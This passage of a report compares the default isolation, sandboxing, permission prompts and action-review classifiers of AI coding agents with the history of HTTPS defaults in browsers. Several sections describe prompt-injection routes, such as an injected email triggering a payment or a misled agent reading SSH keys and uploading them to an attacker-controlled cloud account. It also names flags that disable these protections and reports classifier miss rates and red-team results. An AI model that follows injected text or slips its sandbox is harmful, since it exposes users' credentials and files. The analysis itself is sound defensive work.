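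Product designers already rely on coarse limits. Two of the three tiers in Claude Code's auto mode are fixed rules, and Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* offers four preset modes, from read-only planning to approving every action. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that task-specific rules can't override. Its 2.5% result suggests that even task-specific rules can often stay unchanged after the task starts.

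The case is weaker for an office assistant that handles email, payments and travel in one afternoon. A fixed rule broad enough for all three would let instructions injected through an email trigger a payment during a task that required only a summary. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the fixed rule that blocked only deletion allowed the inappropriate forwarding. Coarse limits also leave everything inside them exposed, including the bookshop's code.

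For recurring coding work, fixed permissions with occasional requests for more are good enough to use now. Assistants with broad access to someone's accounts need rules that fit each task, and the tests so far don't justify letting a model set those rules when the stakes are high.

### What is still missing

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for ordinary programs | Widely used |
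| An agreed way to apply them to agents | IETF working group draft |
| Public certificates for agents | Early proposal |
| Rules that a model writes for each task | Research prototypes, and an option in Gemini CLI |
| Standing rules from a user's approvals | Available in simple form |
| Classifiers that approve each action | On sale, with miss rates from 6% to 81% in different tests |
| A common way to state what a task needs | Missing |

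Researchers also lack good evidence from ordinary work. Conseca and Progent were both tested on invented tasks, and Tsai and Bagdasarian say a proper evaluation would need records of real requests with the correct permissions for each. These records are hard to make because people have to agree on which permissions were correct.

A common format for permissions looks easier and wouldn't require better models. Before ACME, every CA had its own instructions for applicants, and agent tools now differ in a similar way. Progent and Gemini CLI use different formats for their rules, while users adjust auto mode by describing in words what the classifier should trust or block. A developer who moves from Claude Code to Gemini CLI has to set up her limits again.

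## Who could make isolation the default for agents?

The developer with the bookshop bug could manage with a few fixed limits on her agent, but somebody has to turn them on. Most people keep the settings a product comes with. Few people turned on Firefox's strict HTTPS-Only mode, whereas Chrome's prompt reached everyone once Google made it the default. So how many agents work in isolation will depend largely on who sets the defaults and whether anyone can pressure people who leave isolation off.

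Browser makers were unusually well placed to do both. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, so one decision at Google could affect most of the web's users. Every page passes through the browser, which can warn the visitor or block the page. The browser can also detect with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, because it is one end of that connection. By the time Chrome labelled every HTTP page in 2018, most site owners had a cheap way to remove the label. Companies that make agents come closest to this position.

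### What agents isolate by default

The table shows what the main coding agents restricted on a user's own computer in mid- to late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, which covers another Google coding agent. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists some of the switches in the last column.

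| Agent | Default | Optional | How to turn the protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders, and have no network access | Access to chosen servers | `--yolo` |
| Claude Code | No sandbox. On most individual and team plans, a classifier reviews actions | A sandbox for shell commands (`/sandbox`) | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Cursor | A sandbox for most shell commands, with a list of permitted servers. A classifier reviews other actions | Approval before the agent reads files outside the project | "Run Everything" mode |
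| Gemini CLI | No sandbox around the whole program | A container or operating-system sandbox (`-s`) | `--yolo` skips approvals |
| Antigravity CLI | No sandbox, but no access outside the project folder, and the user reviews actions | Sandbox Mode | The settings menu |

Codex has the strictest default of the five. Its agent can still read files anywhere on the computer, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). A prompt injection could lead the agent to read the developer's SSH keys, but the agent would need her approval to contact an attacker's server.

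Cursor's default sandbox also lets the agent read files outside the project, and Cursor did not add an option to restrict this until October 2026. The sandbox's network rules are looser too. The built-in list of permitted servers includes GitHub, Google's programming interfaces and several cloud storage services. Anyone can open an account with some of these companies, so a misled agent could probably send files to an attacker's account there. Claude Cowork had a similar weakness.

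In August 2026, auto mode replaced permission prompts as the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This reduces interruptions but doesn't isolate the agent. Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. It covers only shell commands, and by default those commands can still read SSH keys and cloud passwords. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a set of notes by the software company makandra, advises developers to treat the sandbox as "guardrails, not a jail". Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for an agent that works unattended.

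Products also differ in what happens when a sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. Codex used to allow access to any folder whose permissions it couldn't determine on Linux and Windows, but Vaughan reports that it has blocked such access since version 0.150.0. Like Claude Code, most browsers went ahead when a protection failed, accepting a certificate when their query about whether it had been revoked went unanswered.

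Windows users often get less protection. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Windows, but Gemini CLI's sandbox permanently changes the security level of files it writes to. Zed sandboxes its agent's commands by default, but its sandbox, like those of Claude Code and Cursor, needs WSL, a system for running Linux programs on Windows. Developers who don't use WSL can't run these three sandboxes.

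Isolation is much more consistent in the cloud, because the platform has to keep customers apart anyway. OpenAI runs each Codex cloud task in a container, removes the developer's secrets before the agent starts, and leaves internet access off unless she enables it. Google's *Environments in managed agents* explains how a programmer can request a fresh remote sandbox with a single setting.

Browsing agents need different limits because they have to visit websites to be useful. Companies can restrict OpenAI's agents to approved websites and control uploads and downloads. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an ordinary approval to use a website can last for one turn of the agent's work or a whole conversation. These limits reduce the number of places where an agent can do harm, but an agent can still act on text that a stranger wrote on an approved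 site.

### Prompts that people nearly always approve

Chrome could ask its users about HTTP because most of them saw the question less than once a week. Agents have to ask for permission far more often, even when they run in a sandbox.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. If the bookshop repair took 40 actions, the developer would see:

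`40 × 720 / 10,000 = about 3 prompts`

At five such repairs a day, she would see about 70 prompts in a working week. OpenAI calls its numbers illustrative, and the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox's settings. But even a tenth as many would be far more than most Chrome users see.

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, up from 93% earlier. Most of those requests were probably harmless. Users are evidently willing to disagree with the agent, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan looks dangerous.

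Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

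The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with the shop's only copy of its orders. Some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the failure was large and grew over a session, so it is hard to treat frequent prompts as a serious safeguard.

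Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`. These rules are broader than they look, because Python is a general programming language and an agent can use it to do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff, and one person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

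Agent makers have responded by dropping the option to have users approve every action. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users in May 2026. In August, OpenAI retired a Codex setting that prompted before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Claude Code's new default arrived the same month.

On the web, warnings became rarer for everyone as more sites adopted HTTPS. A developer who puts her agent in a sandbox reduces only the permission prompts she sees herself. Agent makers therefore can't wait for prompts to become rare on their own, as Google did with HTTP warnings.

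### Why "Not isolated" is a harder label

If the bookshop's agent uploads its change to GitHub, GitHub can see the account, the credential and the code, but not whether the agent ran in a locked-down container or had full access to the developer's laptop. The upload looks the same either way. A website that wanted to warn about unisolated agents, or block them, could rely only on the agent's own claim about how it was run.

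The agent's own software starts the sandbox, so it can detect whether the agent is isolated. It could show a "Not isolated" label, and OpenAI already gives its least restricted mode the off-putting name `danger-full-access`. But Chrome put its label on other people's websites, whereas an agent maker would have to label its own product and could avoid doing so by defining isolation loosely.

Any definition also has to account for degrees of isolation, because sandboxes differ in what they block. Gemini CLI alone has six ready-made sandbox profiles for Macs. The default one stops the agent from writing outside the project but leaves the network open, so a misled agent could still read a private file and send it to a stranger. Codex's default sandbox would also let the agent read the file, but it would prevent the agent from sending it, whatever the agent decided.

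HTTPS protection also varies, since a site may use weak keys or encrypt the connection only as far as a content network's server. Browser makers still set a minimum standard and raised it over time. An agent label could start with an equally modest minimum, for example that commands can't write outside the project, read stored credentials or contact unapproved servers. Several of today's default sandboxes would fail because they leave credentials readable. Even a sandbox that passed might be too loose for an assistant that handles payments, so users could trust the label too much, as they did the padlock.

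Services could learn more through attestation, in which a computer's hardware vouches for the software running on it. For the bookshop's agent, it might work like this:

1. As the sandbox starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of its software and settings.
2. The agent contacts GitHub, which replies with a random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
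4. GitHub checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of sandboxes it accepts.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old answer. But the signature proves only which software and settings the chip measured. If the list of permitted servers isn't among them, the developer could allow connections to any server and still pass the check. GitHub would also need proof that the request came from inside the measured sandbox, and not from another program on the laptop reusing the sandbox's answer.

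Cloud platforms could fairly easily attest that an agent is running in a sandbox, since they run many identical sandboxes on machines they control. Laptops vary much more, and every update to the sandbox would change its fingerprint. Some organisation would have to maintain the list of acceptable fingerprints, and it could shut out a small agent maker or a user who had modified open-source software. In 2023, Google engineers proposed attestation for web browsers, called Web Environment Integrity. Critics feared that websites would refuse unusual browsers, and Google abandoned the idea.

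Attestation also has the same problem as DANE, because neither agent makers nor services gain much by adopting it first. Its first users will probably be companies that already do business with each other.

### Other candidates for the browser's role

Several other groups can influence how agents run. The table compares them on the conditions that helped browser makers, except for the availability of a cheap way to comply.

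| Who | A few organisations? | In the path of the agent's actions? | Can see whether the agent is isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system makers | Yes | Yes, on the user's computer | Yes, if they can tell which programs are agents |
| Makers of tool-connection software | Fairly few | Only for tools connected that way | Only on their own side |
| Model providers | Fairly few | Only between the agent and the model | Only if they also run the agent |
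| Websites and services | No | Only for their own service | Not without attestation |
| Employers | No | No, but they can fix the settings | Yes, on computers they manage |
| Governments | Yes | No | Only by inspection |

**Operating systems** already enforce most sandboxes on laptops, but their tools weren't designed for agents. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program that an agent might run, so Cursor's engineers used the older Seatbelt system. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a security rule blocks the tool that Claude Code uses to build its sandbox until an administrator adds an exception. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a separate workspace for agents in Windows 11, off by default. If operating systems came with a good agent sandbox, every agent maker could use it, and Windows users would gain most. But an operating system can't easily force an agent into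 it, because a coding agent looks much like any other program that edits files and runs commands.

**The Model Context Protocol (MCP)**, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. A tool's developer can use it to label an action as destructive, and Codex then always asks for approval. This helps when the developer is honest, but the protocol's designers couldn't check the labels even if they required more of them. Connected tools can also fall outside an agent's sandbox, since the sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor cover only shell commands. Agent makers could fix that by running the tools inside the sandbox too.

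**Model providers** see every request an agent makes to the model, so they know which commands the agent is trying to run but not where those commands will run. They could require customers to isolate agents that use their models, but they couldn't verify this on a customer's computer, and a customer who objected could switch to a model that anyone can download and run. Providers have more influence when they offer the sandbox themselves, as Google does with its managed agents.

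**Websites and services** can check an agent's credentials, though they can't tell whether it runs in a sandbox. GitHub can tell whether a key gives access to all of the developer's projects or only one, and whether it expires in an hour or never. A service could warn about broad, permanent keys and later refuse them from automated programs. This wouldn't isolate the agent or protect the other files on the laptop. But it meets more of the browser makers' conditions than a label for sandboxes would, because the service can check the key's limits itself and the customer can comply by requesting a narrower key.

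### Employers, insurers and governments

An employer can require isolation today, because the main products let administrators fix the settings on employees' computers. OpenAI says its own staff can use Codex only inside its sandbox, and that Codex must request approval before contacting an unfamiliar domain. OpenAI's *Permissions* settings let an administrator list the sets of limits that employees may choose from. Codex rejects any set that isn't on the list, including ones that OpenAI adds in later versions.

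Administrators can turn on Claude Code's sandbox for everyone, stop the program from starting without it, and prevent the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it. But they can't stop developers from adding commands to the list of exceptions that run outside the sandbox.

Such settings let a company turn on isolation for all its employees, as Wix turned on HTTPS for its florists. But employers can use the same controls to promote other kinds of protection. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, which gave them a classifier rather than a sandbox. Company settings also don't cover hobbyists or freelancers, and a small business may have nobody to manage them.

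Insurers could add to this pressure by asking about a company's agent settings before selling it cyber insurance. A settings file is easier to check than a promise that staff read their prompts. But to price the risk, insurers would need to know how much less harm isolated agents cause, and nobody has measured that well.

Governments can start, as employers do, with the agents their own staff use. The 2015 order on HTTPS gave US federal agencies a deadline and a clear test. A similar order for agents would also give companies that want to sell to the government more reason to offer isolation. Somebody would first have to write a test for isolation. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit what they can reach. The request didn't require anyone to isolate agents, but the answers could help produce a definition of isolation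 that buyers and regulators share.

Broader laws may also matter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to sell them in a secure default configuration. It probably covers coding agents that people install on their computers. The requirement is general, so regulators or courts may have to decide whether an agent that starts without a sandbox satisfies it. A maker could argue that a classifier or a permission prompt is secure enough.

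### Does competition reward the safest agent or the quietest?

Competition may favour the agents that ask for approval least often. Flowhat (2026), a technology blog, argues that coding agents now compete partly on how much friction they remove while staying trustworthy. A sandbox that interferes with work is a disadvantage in that competition. The blogger DeepakNess turned on the sandbox in Google's Antigravity, which was off by default, but turned it off again after it kept asking him to run the same command to repair a folder's permissions. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, although teams that choose auto mode may differ in other ways.

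The opposing view is that a sandbox is one of the best ways to reduce permission prompts. Codex, Cursor and Zed all turned one on by default, although no law or label forced them to, and it spares their users many prompts. Users also have a more direct interest in safety than website owners had, because a misled agent can destroy the users' own files.

Agent makers also compete on security. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the result. The test also measured how well the models and their reviewers resisted attacks, so an agent with weak isolation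 could still have done well.

Both views fit what companies have done so far. Competition has reduced prompts everywhere, but it has produced isolation mainly where users hardly notice it. A limit on writing outside the project folder rarely interferes with work, and Codex, Cursor and Zed all have one by default. Limits on reading and network access block more ordinary work, and makers have been less willing to impose them. Codex turns off network access for commands by default, which shows that a popular agent can be stricter. If users don't leave because of it, other makers have less reason to avoid the same limit.

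For coding agents, the makers are therefore the most likely to make basic isolation the default, and employers are the most likely to insist on more. Nobody yet has the power over unisolated agents that Chrome has over unencrypted sites. The services that agents call could come closest if they refused broad, permanent keys. Office assistants need broader access and are further from being isolated by default.
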